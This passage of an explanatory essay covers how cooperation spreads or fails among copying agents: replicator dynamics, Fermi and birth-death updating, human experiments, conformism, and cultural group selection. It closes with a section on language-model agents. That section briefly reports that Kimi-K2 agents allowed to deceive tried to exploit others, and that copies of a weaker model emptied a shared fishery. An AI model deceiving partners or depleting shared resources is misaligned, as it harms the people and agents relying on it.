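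Agents that can't see each other's payoffs can use a rule from Schlag that depends only on the copier's own payoff. The agent copies whomever it observes with a probability that rises as its payoff falls, from 0 when it earns 3 to 1 when it earns nothing. On average, this rule improves payoffs as fast as the proportional rule does, but agents switch more often, sometimes to a principle that has just done worse.

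Schlag's guarantee assumes that an agent's partners don't change their behaviour. A good copying rule therefore helps agents find the principle with the highest payoff at the moment, even if that principle will lower everyone's payoff once it spreads, as defection does when agents can't read one another.

### From copying to replicator dynamics

When agents meet in pairs and copy one another under the proportional rule, the result is replicator dynamics. The earlier rerun of the tournament produced the same pattern simply by giving successful principles a larger share.

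Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the population that holds principle *i*, and πᵢ its average payoff. Each agent observes one other agent at random. If the other agent earned a higher payoff, the observer copies its principle with probability *s* times the difference in payoff.

1. An agent with principle *i* observes one with principle *j* in a fraction *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ of all observations. The reverse happens equally often.
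2. If *i* pays more, holders of *j* switch to *i* with probability *s*(πᵢ − πⱼ), and nobody switches the other way. If *j* pays more, the flow reverses. In both cases, principle *i* makes a net gain from *j* of *sp*ᵢ*p*ⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ), which is negative when *j* pays more.
3. Adding up these gains over every principle *j* gives the total change in the share of *i*. The shares add up to 1, and the payoffs weighted by their shares add up to the population's average, π̄.

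The result is the replicator equation:

Change in *p*ᵢ = *sp*ᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

A principle therefore spreads when the agents who follow it get higher payoffs than the average, at a rate proportional to that advantage and to the share of agents who already follow it. When payoffs depend on luck, the equation still describes the expected change, because the probability of switching is proportional to the difference in payoffs.

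The four agents from the payoff table make a simple test. If each starts with a quarter of the population, their average payoffs are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and the population's average is 1.5625. With *s* at a third, the shares change as follows:

| Principle | Average payoff at the start | Difference from the average | Share after one round | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | −0.5625 | 20.3% | 0.9% |
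| **Unconditional defector** | 1.5 | −0.0625 | 24.5% | 4.0% |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 1.75 | +0.1875 | 26.6% | 40.2% |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 2 | +0.4375 | 28.6% | 54.9% |

Only conditional and reciprocal cooperators grow in the first round. Defectors start just below the average and decline faster as their victims disappear. Once both unconditional types have gone, the other two earn 2 in every trade, and the equation leaves their shares alone. (As before, this assumes that reciprocal cooperators manage to cooperate with each other.)

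The equation describes a very large population. Schlag showed that, for any given number of rounds, a finite population stays close to the equation's predictions if the population is large enough and each agent observes another at random. In a population of a dozen agents, a few lucky payoffs or chance meetings could reverse the result.

### The Fermi rule

Many simulations use a different formula, which researchers call the Fermi rule because it has the same shape as one in physics associated with Enrico Fermi. Rose observes Bill and copies his principle with probability

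1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_Bill − π_Rose)))

The parameter β, the intensity of selection, determines how strongly a payoff difference moves the copier. At zero, Rose ignores the payoffs and tosses a coin. As β grows, she comes closer to always copying Bill when he has done better and never when he has done worse. This table compares the rule with proportional copying:

| Bill's payoff minus Rose's | Proportional rule | Fermi, β = 0.1 | Fermi, β = 1 | Fermi, β = 10 |
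|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 0% | 48% | 27% | Almost 0% |
| **0** | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **+0.25** | 8% | 51% | 56% | 92% |
| **+1** | 33% | 52% | 73% | Almost 100% |

Unlike the proportional rule, the Fermi rule sometimes makes an agent copy somebody who is doing worse. *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes* (2021) treats this as realistic because people make mistakes when they imitate. When β is small, agents copy in both directions almost equally often, so the population follows replicator dynamics slowly. When β is large, the Fermi rule acts like the obvious rule and has the same problem with luck. If agents compare single payoffs in the safe and risky example, the risky principle still gains slightly when β is 1 but loses when β is 2.

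The right value of β depends on the units of payoff. Changing the unit from caps to hundredths of a cap multiplies every payoff difference by a hundred, so β has to fall by the same factor to keep the behaviour unchanged. The tax model used 0.5, while two recent simulations of cooperation on grids, *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) and *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), used 10. Before borrowing either value, the designer needs to know how it compares with typical payoff differences in the game.

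### When the updating rule decides the outcome

So far, any agent could observe any other. If agents trade with and copy only their neighbours, cooperators can survive in clusters without reading anyone's principle. Whether they spread can then depend on a seemingly minor detail of the copying rule.

In a ring of agents, each agent trades with its two neighbors. Every agent either always cooperates or always defects, and a long block of cooperators sits next to a long block of defectors. At the boundary, the last cooperator earns 2 from its two trades, and the first defector earns 4. One place further from the boundary on each side, the cooperator earns 4 and the defector earns 2.

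Under the first rule, a randomly chosen agent replaces its principle with one of its neighbours', and is more likely to copy the higher scorer. Biologists call this death–birth updating, because in their version the agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place. If the first defector updates, it chooses between a cooperator and a defector that both scored 2. If the last cooperator updates, it chooses between a cooperator and a defector that both scored 4. Neither side has an advantage, so the boundary moves at random.

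If a cap is worth 3 instead of 2 to the person who receives it, the updating defector compares a cooperator who has 3 with a defector who has 2. The updating cooperator compares a cooperator who has 6 with a defector who has 5. The cooperator has more in both cases, so cooperation tends to spread.

It loses that advantage if the updating agent also considers its own score and may keep its principle. The first defector has a score of 5, more than either neighbour, so it will often keep defecting. Cooperators on the ring then need a cap to be worth more than 4 to the receiver.

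Under a third rule, the designer picks an agent, with high scorers more likely to be picked, and that agent passes its principle to a random neighbour. The boundary between cooperators and defectors moves only when one of the two agents beside it passes its principle across. The defector in that pair always earns more than the cooperator, so defectors have the advantage however valuable the cap is.

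*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives the general conditions. In its model, every agent has *k* neighbours, and a cooperator loses *c* to give each neighbour a benefit *b*. Handing over a cap fits this model, with *c* equal to 1 and *b* equal to what the cap is worth to the receiver.

| Updating rule | What happens at each step | When selection favours cooperation |
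|---|---|---|
| **Death–birth** | A random agent drops its principle and copies a neighbour, favouring high scorers | *b*/*c* > *k* |
| **Imitation** | A random agent keeps its principle or copies a neighbour, favouring high scorers and counting its own score | *b*/*c* > *k* + 2 |
| **Birth–death** | An agent, more likely a high scorer, passes its principle to a random neighbour | Never |

On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the benefit must exceed four times the cost under the first rule and six times under the second, so the original cap exchange, with a ratio of 2, fails under both. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the first condition by comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same place. The cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours, which brings it an extra *b*, but it bears a cost of *c* for each of its *k* neighbours. Under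 birth–death updating, the competing pair are neighbours, so the defector also benefits from the cooperator next to it. This cancels the benefit the cooperator gets from its extra cooperative neighbour and leaves the cooperator with only the costs.

"Favours" here means only that a single cooperator among *N* agents has a probability above 1/*N* of taking over the whole population, where 1/*N* is its chance if payoffs make no difference. In a population of a hundred, that may be only slightly more than 1%. The derivation assumes that payoffs affect copying only weakly and that the population is much larger than the number of neighbours. Simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues agreed well with it, though they suggest that a ratio above *k* is necessary but not sufficient.

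In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found that the negative result for birth–death updating holds for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on networks where all agents have the same number of neighbours.

Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, call it troubling that cooperation should depend on whether a model puts birth or death first, since nature follows neither order strictly. They propose mixing the two processes. Someone who designs agents, however, does choose the order, perhaps without noticing. A service that takes programs from the top of a leaderboard and installs them on random neighbours' machines resembles birth–death updating. Letting agents look for a replacement themselves is closer to one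 of the other two rules.

### How people revise their choices

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) tested which rule people follow by having 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. They played in groups of sixteen on a four-by-four grid whose edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. In fifteen groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in ten they changed every round.

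In the first rounds, 62% of choices matched the rule of copying the most successful neighbour. That overstates how much copying took place, because with only two moves a random choice matches the rule half the time. Using a model that allowed for this, Traulsen and colleagues estimated that only about 24% of the early choices were real imitation, rising to roughly 70% by the last round.

The students were more likely to switch when a neighbour had earned more by doing the opposite. The Fermi rule fitted this with an intensity of about 1.2. If the differences are in euros, as the payoffs were, a player would have about a 77% chance of copying a neighbour who had earned one euro more.

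Players also changed their move about a quarter of the time when all four neighbours had made the same move as they had, so there was no different move to copy. The rate was 28% for cooperators, from only 45 cases, and 25% for defectors, from 1,400. By contrast, the simulation in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* lets agents pick a random principle once in 100,000 updates.

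Fixed neighbours didn't help cooperation. It started at about 70% in both treatments and declined similarly. Traulsen and colleagues attribute this to the spontaneous switching, which breaks up clusters of cooperators. Grujic, Rohl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent strategy updating in spatial and non-spatial behavioral experiments*, also concluded from data on 400 players on such a grid that the way people update their strategies doesn't promote cooperation on networks. Neither result refutes the condition for death–birth updating. In the students' game, cooperating cost 10 cents and gave the neighbour 30, a ratio of 3, below the 4 that the condition requires.

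A further limitation of the experiment is that Traulsen and colleagues counted every change of move as a change of strategy. A student who cooperated until a neighbour defected, and then defected too, might have been following tit for tat all along. Some of the apparent copying and exploring may have been students responding to events under a fixed principle, so the measured rates are a doubtful guide for agents that copy whole principles.

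### Copying the successful or the common

People differ in what they want to know about others before they decide. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) used this difference to test whether copying successful people undermines cooperation.

First, 200 people played several games in groups of five. Before each decision, players could pay a little for up to four pieces of information about the rest of their group. In nearly 87% of requests, players asked either what all four others had done or what two of them had done and earned. Most people stuck to one kind of request.

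A month later, the researchers regrouped 160 of the players by this habit. In a social dilemma, groups of players who looked at what was common cooperated significantly more than groups of players who looked at success, and earned more as a result. The two kinds of player cooperated almost equally often in the first round (36% and 35% of the time), before they could learn anything, so it is unlikely that one kind was simply nicer. A simulation that gave agents simplified versions of the two habits produced a similar gap.

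Only eight groups consisted of success-seekers, and the researchers sorted people by their existing habits, so some other difference between them could have contributed. The result still fits the theory's prediction. In this game defection paid more whatever the others did, and people who copied high earners mostly copied defectors.

The players, however, could only choose between two moves, and couldn't adopt a principle that treated cooperators and defectors differently. The experiment produced the same outcome with people as with the five traders without communication. It gives no reason to expect that outcome where conditional cooperators can recognise each other and outscore defectors. A designer who wants agents to copy successful agents should first check that cooperators can do well in that setting.

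Conformist copying usually means adopting the most common principle more often than its share alone would predict. In a simple version, an agent looks at three others and adopts the principle most of them follow. It then adopts a principle held by 60% of the population 65% of the time, and one held by 10% less than 3% of the time. The players who looked at what was common didn't copy this way. Those who had defected switched to cooperation about 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw, while those who had cooperated were more likely to continue if others did too.

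As van den Berg and colleagues note, conformism is neutral about content and makes it extremely hard for any rare behaviour to spread. In the cap exchange, when conditional cooperators and defectors can all read each other, proportional copying alone lets the cooperators spread from any share above zero in a large population. If agents instead follow the majority of three in one update out of ten, cooperators spread only once they hold more than 20% of the population. If agents do so in half of all updates, the threshold rises to 43%.

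Copying the majority can also protect a principle that would otherwise die out. If unconditional cooperators make up 95% of a population and defectors the other 5%, the defectors won't take over as long as more than about 27% of updates follow the majority. But conformism protects a population of defectors at least as much against newcomers who cooperate. A designer could leave conformism out at the start and add it once the desired principle is common, at the risk of entrenching a mistake.

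### When to copy and when to explore

An agent that only copies can never find a principle that no agent already holds. Schlag's best rule has this limitation by design, because an untried action might be the worst one available. Some agents therefore have to try new principles, and the designer has to decide how often.

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, compared rules for learning in a computer tournament. Each entry could learn behaviour by watching others or by trying things itself, in an environment that kept changing. Entries that copied heavily did remarkably well, even when trying things oneself took no more effort, although earlier theory had mostly predicted that a mixture would do best. The winner, discountmachine, copied almost exclusively and gave older information less weight.

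According to *Why Copy Others?*, copying worked well because individuals frequently performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw a selection of good options rather than a random sample. Timing also mattered. In the University of St Andrews' *The art of copying*, Rendell explains that the most successful entries copied when their payoffs dropped.

A trading agent could use the same trigger, looking for a new principle only when its average payoff falls. Such a drop is often the first sign that a new kind of partner has arrived. Old scores should count for less, because the mix of partners may have changed since.

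The tournament's lesson about sorting applies less easily to social dilemmas. Its entries were learning about an environment, where what works for one agent usually works for others. In a dilemma, the behaviour that benefits an agent most may be exploitation, and an observer who copies it learns what the designer wanted to avoid.

Copying errors also produce new behaviour. Rendell suggested that they may be an important source of it, and that copying is still useful despite them. Longer written principles are more likely to be miscopied. If each line has a 1% chance of being miscopied, a twenty-line principle arrives intact about 82% of the time. Software can copy a file exactly, so the designer can choose the error rate, but language models that pass principles on in their own words will make errors without being told to.

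More exploration can change which principle prevails. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) simulated a hundred agents playing a public goods game in groups of five. The agents sometimes picked a principle at random and otherwise always copied a better scorer. When they could only cooperate or defect, defectors stayed ahead at every rate of exploration. When they could also pay to punish defectors, defectors still won at low rates, but cooperators came out ahead when half of all updates were random.

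At that rate, random choice alone keeps at least a sixth of the population in each of the three groups, so defectors constantly face punishers, and cooperation depends on this supply of them. It is doubtful whether such a population has a cooperative norm, since no agent keeps a principle for long.

### Copying part of a principle

A copier that can read another agent's program could take only the part it lacks. In his 1998 essay on borrowing, which Orr reviewed, Danielson used genetic programming, which breeds programs by exchanging pieces of their code.

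Two short programs illustrate the method:

- Program A is the conditional cooperator. If the partner would cooperate with a cooperator, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.
- Program B looks for victims. If the partner would cooperate even with a defector, it defects. Otherwise, it cooperates.

Against an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a conditional cooperator, both programs earn 5 in total. B earns 3 against the unconditional cooperator but cooperates with the defector and earns nothing. If B's final instruction, "cooperate", is swapped with the whole of A, the new B defects against partners that would cooperate even with a defector, and treats everyone else as A would. That makes it Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which earns 6. But A is left with only "cooperate", so it becomes an unconditional cooperator and earns 4.

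Copying whole principles could not have produced the reciprocal cooperator from these two, because replicator dynamics only change the shares of principles that are already present. Borrowing can create new principles, so the designer doesn't have to think of every principle in advance. But many of the combinations will be useless or harmful, so each needs testing before anyone adopts it.

Borrowing also breaks up combinations that work only as a whole. For example, an agent that borrows a blue badge without the rule that goes with it becomes the kind of mimic that ended cooperation among the badge wearers. If principles have one part that agents display and another that determines how they act, copying the parts separately will keep producing cheats. The designer can prevent this by making agents copy both parts together.

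Agents that can't read code may copy strategies piecemeal, even if the designer doesn't want them to. Cressman and Schlag (1998), in *Updating Strategies Through Observed Play*, studied agents that see what others do but not the strategy behind it. These agents adopt the behaviour they have observed, which Cressman and Schlag call pasting. The agents eventually learn the efficient strategy if the decisions within a task are unrelated, but may not if an early decision affects which decisions come later.

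Rose faces this problem if she learns by watching Bill, a conditional cooperator, in a population where everyone cooperates. She sees him hand over his cap every time and never sees how he treats a defector, because there are none. She can't copy the part of his principle that protects him, so she may become an unconditional cooperator. To pass on the whole principle, Bill would have to show her the code or explain it, or the designer would have to send in an occasional defector so she could watch him respond.

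## How copying differs from genetic inheritance

To copy Bill's principle, Rose has to watch him deal with a defector, which she wouldn't need to do if she could inherit it. A young animal receives a full set of genes, half from each parent, including genes whose effects never appeared in its parents. Copying and genetic inheritance still have so much in common that researchers often use results about one to explain the other. Not all of these results carry over, and several of the exceptions concern cooperation.

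### One equation, two mechanisms

Copying and genetic inheritance both need variation, selection and retention. In copying, agents must differ in their principles, those differences must affect how many others adopt each principle, and agents must keep a principle long enough to pass it on. The replicator equation, derived earlier from agents copying one another, also describes organisms that reproduce asexually and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

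Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008), in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, compared two models. In one, helping changes how many offspring an individual has, and in the other, it changes how often others imitate that individual. If everyone mixes freely, a principle's expected number of successors in both models is its holder's payoff divided by the population's average. The formulas differ once the population is divided into groups.

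The mechanisms behind the equation differ in several ways:

| | Genes | Copied principles |
|---|---|---|
| **What passes on** | A full set of instructions, including unused ones | Visible behaviour, or a written rule or program |
| **From whom** | One or two parents | Anyone the copier can observe, or several sources at once |
| **How fast** | Once a generation | As often as agents compare results |
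| **Where novelty comes from** | Mutations, which arise whether or not they are useful | Copying errors and deliberate changes |
| **What happens to a failing holder** | It leaves few offspring or none | It adopts another principle and carries on |

Copying is much faster than genetic inheritance, even among people. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* (2025) describes social inventions that become dominant within a few generations, far faster than instincts evolve. The difference is larger still for software agents, which can copy a file in seconds.

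Learned behaviour can also spread through births. Lehmann and colleagues cite a finding that Australian Roman Catholics had 40% higher reproductive fitness than nonreligious Australians. If children keep their parents' religion, it can spread without anyone imitating successful people. Something similar happens in software when an owner makes money with an agent and installs ten more copies.

### When selection and deliberation disagree

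In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution*, an essay in the 1998 volume that Danielson edited, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober criticised a shortcut that treats natural selection as a slow kind of reasoning. The shortcut is to predict which trait will evolve by asking which trait a rational individual would choose if it wanted as many offspring as possible. This often works. For example, a zebra living among lions would choose to run faster. Orr highly recommended the essay to people who build simulations, and noted that many followers of evolutionary theory think of rationality as a kind of evolution within one individual.

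The shortcut fails in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose cooperators have an 80% chance of meeting another cooperator, while defectors have only a 20% chance. With the original cap payoffs, cooperators average 1.6 and defectors 1.4, so selection favours cooperation. But if Rose is rational and takes her partner's move as given, she will still keep her cap, because that earns her one more. This dominance argument for defection leaves out the difference between the two chances. In general, selection favours cooperation when that difference, here 0.6, exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit, here 0.5.

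Sober recognised that his conclusion depends on the dominance argument, which some decision theorists reject. They disagree over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects you to choose. Causal decision theorists think you should ignore what your choice reveals about the box, because choosing can't change what is in it, while evidential decision theorists think you should take it into account. If Rose reasons evidentially and treats her own move as evidence of her partner's, she compares 1.6 with 1.4 and cooperates, which agrees with the result of selection. So the shortcut of using rationality to predict evolution can still work if the imaginary reasoner uses the right decision theory, but we would first have to settle which theory is right.

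Sober also used the repeated dilemma to contrast deliberation with selection, and one way they can differ is that selection acts only on strategies already in the population. Suppose a population contains only tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, and every match lasts exactly ten rounds. Tit for tat does better than defection once more than a ninth of the population plays it. A deliberator who knows the length would reason backwards from the last round and defect throughout. The first step in that reasoning is to consider a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, but selection can't favour such a player if the population doesn't contain one. If one is added, it earns 21 against tit for tat, while tit for tat earns 20 against itself, and cooperation can begin to unravel from the last round.

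An agent that simply copies high scorers behaves like selection. In the 80–20 population, cooperators earn 1.6 and defectors 1.4, so it takes up cooperation. An agent that thinks before copying may notice that a cooperator would earn 2.6 by defecting against the same partners. Language models can reason this way, so some may deliberate instead of copying, even when a designer tells them to adopt whatever has worked for others.

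### How cooperation evolves in biology

Biologists explain much cooperation by kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition in 1964 as *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins.

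When an agent hands over a cap, the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, so genetic inheritance would favor giving only if relatedness exceeded one half. Siblings would only break even. If a cap were worth 3 to the recipient, siblings would trade, while cousins would need a cap worth more than 8.

Reciprocity works between unrelated animals if they are likely to meet again. In the earlier calculation, tit for tat resisted defectors when the chance of another round, *w*, exceeded one half. That is the condition *wb* > *c*, with *w* in place of relatedness. *Why humans might help strangers* mentions another substitute for relatedness, interdependence. An animal that needs its companions alive benefits from their welfare, even if they never return a favour.

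Selection can also act between groups. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size, and unconditional cooperators make up 80% of one and 20% of the other. Agents trade only within their group, and a cap is worth 3 to the recipient.

| | Group with 80% cooperators | Group with 20% cooperators | Average over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators earn** | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| **Defectors earn** | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |

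Cooperators earn more overall because most of them live in the group where cooperation is common, even though defectors earn more within each group. If the two groups contribute to the next generation in proportion to what they earn, cooperation increases in the population. The increase won't last unless something keeps the groups different, because defectors are becoming more common within both.

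Hamilton's rule gives the same answer here. A cooperator has a 68% chance of meeting a cooperator, and a defector has a 32% chance. The difference, 0.36, takes the place of *r*. Multiplied by the benefit of 3, it gives 1.08, slightly more than the cost of 1. Kin selection and selection between groups are closely connected because both depend on what biologists call assortment, meaning that cooperators benefit from cooperation more often than defectors do.

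### What replaces relatedness

When agents copy their principles, two agents by different designers can hold the same principle and two descendants of one program can hold opposite ones, so ancestry no longer determines whether agents share a principle. In place of genetic relatedness, *r*, Lehmann and colleagues use cultural relatedness, which measures how much more likely an agent's partner is to hold a principle if the agent holds it too.

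Copying can raise cultural relatedness far above genetic relatedness. If everyone in a group copies the same teacher, they all end up with the same principle, even if no two of them are genetically related. Lehmann and colleagues cite evidence that innovations spread when the rest of a village imitates a few opinion leaders.

Danielson's agents achieve assortment differently, by choosing whom to help. Unlike an unconditional cooperator, a conditional cooperator that reads its partners without error does not depend on meeting the right ones. If its partners are all either conditional cooperators or defectors, every cap it gives away goes to another holder of its own principle. The effective relatedness between giver and receiver is then 1, and cooperation is advantageous whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

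Animals seldom manage this, because a gene would have to produce a visible mark, the ability to recognise it and the urge to help others that have it. Biologists call such a gene a green-beard gene, after Richard Dawkins's imaginary example. Like the blue badge, it is vulnerable to individuals that have the mark but don't help.

### Competition between groups that copy

For groups whose members can't read one another, what matters is how much the groups differ. Geneticists measure this with *F*ST, the share of a population's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. In the example with 80% and 20% cooperators, it is 0.36, equal to the difference in chances.

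*Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) sets out the usual model, in which an altruist gives up *c* to produce a total benefit *b* that the whole group shares. Altruism can spread if *F*ST is greater than *c*/*b*, whatever the average share of altruists in the population.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared the cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring groups. They measured cultural differences using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. They concluded that selection between large groups is more plausible for culture than for genes. According to Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*, they had good reason to think their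 cultural estimates were too low.

Later measurements show a similar gap. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, report cultural values about ten times the relevant genetic ones. They also cite a separate analysis of the World Values Survey, which compared the United States and China with other countries and found values from 0.10 to 0.20. The condition above turns these into requirements, taking the genetic values to be exactly a tenth of the cultural ones:

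| *F*ST | Benefit to the group needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|
| **0.20 (upper cultural value)** | More than 5 |
| **0.10 (lower cultural value)** | More than 10 |
| **0.02 (a tenth of the upper value)** | More than 50 |
| **0.01 (a tenth of the lower value)** | More than 100 |

The requirement is much easier to meet with culture, but still demanding. In Gauthier's example, ten people could each pay $5 for a public good, and each payment brings the group $10. That is only twice the cost, which would not be enough even at the upper cultural value. The surveys also cover attitudes in general, and groups that differ greatly in their beliefs about religion or marriage may differ much less in willingness to cooperate.

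Cultural differences between groups can survive migration that erases genetic ones. People who move between groups bring their genes with them, which makes the groups more alike genetically, but they often adopt local customs. Suppose a failed group joins a successful one and makes up a tenth of the merged population. If everyone then follows the majority among three others, the share holding the newcomers' principle falls from 10% to 2.8% after one round of copying and to 0.2% after two, while the newcomers' genes still make up a tenth of the total. MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009), which summarises the argument of Bell and colleagues, says that selection on culture can therefore be strong where genetic selection between groups is weakest.

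*Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges of the Anthropocene* lists three forms of cultural group selection: successful groups may outlast or replace others, have their practices copied by other groups, or attract people from elsewhere. The last two can happen without any group dying out. Trading platforms could compete in all three ways if agents were free to leave one for another.

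Handley and Mathew also found that Kenyan herders were more willing to cooperate with hypothetical strangers from culturally similar groups. This is what one would expect if competition between cultural groups had shaped cooperation. But people might also simply trust strangers whose behaviour they can predict, so the finding doesn't settle how the pattern arose.

Beheim and Bell show that larger differences between groups, measured as a higher *F*ST, can hold back behaviour that benefits a group when its value depends on how common it is. In some situations a group does best with a mixture of behaviours, for example when some members must search for customers while others make deliveries. A group in which everyone does the same job would fail, even if all its members were willing to help.

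### When copying works against helping

Lehmann and colleagues questioned whether social learning favours helping more than genetic inheritance does. Their models have a very large number of groups with *N* members each. Helping leaves the helper worse off, and the other members of its group share a benefit equally, whoever they are.

The argument starts from a known result for genes. If most young stay where they were born, neighbours are related, which ought to favour helping. But each group has room for only *N* adults. When an animal helps its neighbours, they have more young, which compete with its own young for those places. In this model the added competition exactly cancels the advantage of helping relatives, so helping that reduces the helper's own reproduction doesn't spread, however much it benefits the neighbours.

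#### Learning from a leader

In the first model, helping still affects only the number of offspring, but after the young grow up, the adults learn from one another without regard to payoffs. Each adult copies its group's single leader with probability *t* and otherwise a random member. In a large group, cultural relatedness is *t*².

If nine in ten adults copy the leader and one in eight young move to another group, helping spreads when the benefit is just over twice the cost. If half of the young move, the benefit only needs to be about 1.3 times the cost. Migration makes it easier for helping to spread here because young that leave no longer compete with the neighbours' young, while copying the leader makes each group uniform again. The result holds for groups of any size, which supports the view that culture can extend cooperation to large groups.

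It is less clear whether learning from non-parents would evolve because it supports helping. Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission under random group formation*, studied how helping and the way of learning evolve together. According to Lehmann and colleagues, that work found that the benefits of helping were too small to make learning from non-parents spread in large groups. Animals and people must have acquired it for other reasons, but a designer can simply build it into artificial agents.

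#### Imitating high scorers

In the other model, helping has no effect on offspring and changes only whom others imitate. An agent usually looks at a member of its own group, and the further that member's payoff is above the group's average, the more likely the agent is to copy it. Otherwise, the agent looks at members of other groups in the same way. Lehmann and colleagues found that helping never spreads if all agents update at once.

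Their formula implies that help will decline even when it doesn't reduce the helper's own payoff, because it raises the scores of the helper's nearest competitors. Agents can gain by doing harm instead. In groups of five where agents look outside their own group one time in ten, an agent benefits from giving up 1 unit of its own payoff if this lowers the other members' payoffs by a total of about 10.

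Copying differs from genetic inheritance because a principle stays in its original group when another group copies it, whereas a young animal that leaves home no longer competes there. Let *m* be the chance that an animal leaves home in the genetic case, and the chance that an agent looks outside its group in the copying case. Two young animals compete at home only if both stay, which has probability (1 − *m*)². Under imitation, an agent competes with its neighbours whenever somebody in the group looks at a fellow member, which has probability 1 − *m*. If *m* is one fifth, competition at home has a weight of 0.64 for genes and 0.80 for imitation. In the genetic case, the benefits and harms of helping neighbours already cancel out, so the extra competition under imitation makes helping a disadvantage.

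This doesn't contradict the measurements by Bell and colleagues. The condition on *F*ST assumes that a group's success translates fully into the spread of its principles. Lehmann and colleagues show that even when groups differ greatly, selection may not favor helping if most of the gain goes to rivals competing for the same imitators.

The negative result depends on several other assumptions:

- If agents update one at a time, selection favours neither help nor harm, though costly helping still doesn't spread.
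- If agents judge a payoff against the average of the whole population rather than of one group, helping spreads under Hamilton's rule, with cultural relatedness as *r*.
- If a norm benefits its followers once enough of the group has adopted it, chance can carry a small group past that point, and the norm can then spread to other groups. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had modelled a norm of this kind in 2002, which is partly why they reached a more hopeful conclusion.

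Software resembles the imitation model more than the genetic one, because copying a program leaves the original running. A designer who divides agents into groups should therefore not have them compare scores only within their own group. Comparing scores across all agents isn't enough on its own, because the birth–death rule also picks high scorers from the whole population and never favours cooperation.

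The helpers in these models also help unconditionally. Agents that can recognise defectors don't raise defectors' scores, so they avoid much of the competition that defeats unconditional helpers. Lehmann and colleagues note that recognising kin and punishing defectors both favour helping in other models. Their result is therefore a stronger warning about groups of unconditional helpers than about Danielson's proposal.

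### What is different about artificial agents

Animals inherit rules they can't inspect, and people mostly imitate behaviour without seeing the rules behind it. An artificial agent can copy another agent's rule directly, including instructions it has never seen the other agent use. This difference should help cooperation more than any other, because an agent that copies a conditional principle also copies its defence against defectors. But an agent that can read another agent's code to copy it can also search it for weaknesses.

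Exact duplication also helps cooperative principles spread. Text comparison and the default rule for partners with the same principle both work best between perfect copies, and small errors don't build up in a long program as agents pass it on. But duplicates share every flaw, so a defector that finds a way to exploit one can exploit them all, and copying without errors produces no variant that might resist.

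Designers can help cooperation get started by introducing the first two conditional cooperators on the same day instead of waiting for chance to produce them. Their edits are more dangerous once cooperation is established, because a norm that looks secure against random changes may fail against deliberate ones. An exploiter that needs five separate changes might take a very long time to arise by mutation if the first four bring no advantage, but a programmer can make all five in an afternoon. Like Sober's rational player, the programmer also asks what would be best for one owner's agent if the other agents stay as they are. In the ten-round match, the programmer would therefore write an agent that defects in the last round.

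Populations in which many agents run on the same language model are the hardest to judge, because the agents may behave alike without any copying. If the model tends to cooperate, its agents will often meet cooperative partners. But agents that share a model don't always follow the same principle. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, all the agents ran on Kimi-K2, yet those whose instructions allowed deception still tried to exploit the others. Similar agents don't always cooperate, either. In the fishing game of Piatti and colleagues, five copies of a weaker model emptied the lake of fish.

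A shared model also reduces the variation that selection needs. If every agent in every group cooperates to the same degree, there is no variation for *F*ST to measure, and neither copying nor competition between groups can increase cooperation. The company that trains the model could then change the whole population's behaviour with one update, for better or worse, without any agent comparing scores.

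Shared models may bring deliberation closer to selection, though. Suppose Rose's and Bill's agents know that they run on the same model with the same instructions. Each then has good reason to expect the other to reach the same conclusion. An agent that reasons evidentially would cooperate in the cap exchange if its partner were at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate given that the agent itself did. An agent that reasons causally would still defect, and so would its duplicate. Agents with the same model can therefore each end up with 2 caps' worth or 1, depending on how the model reasons about its copies.

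## Keeping cooperation stable after it has spread

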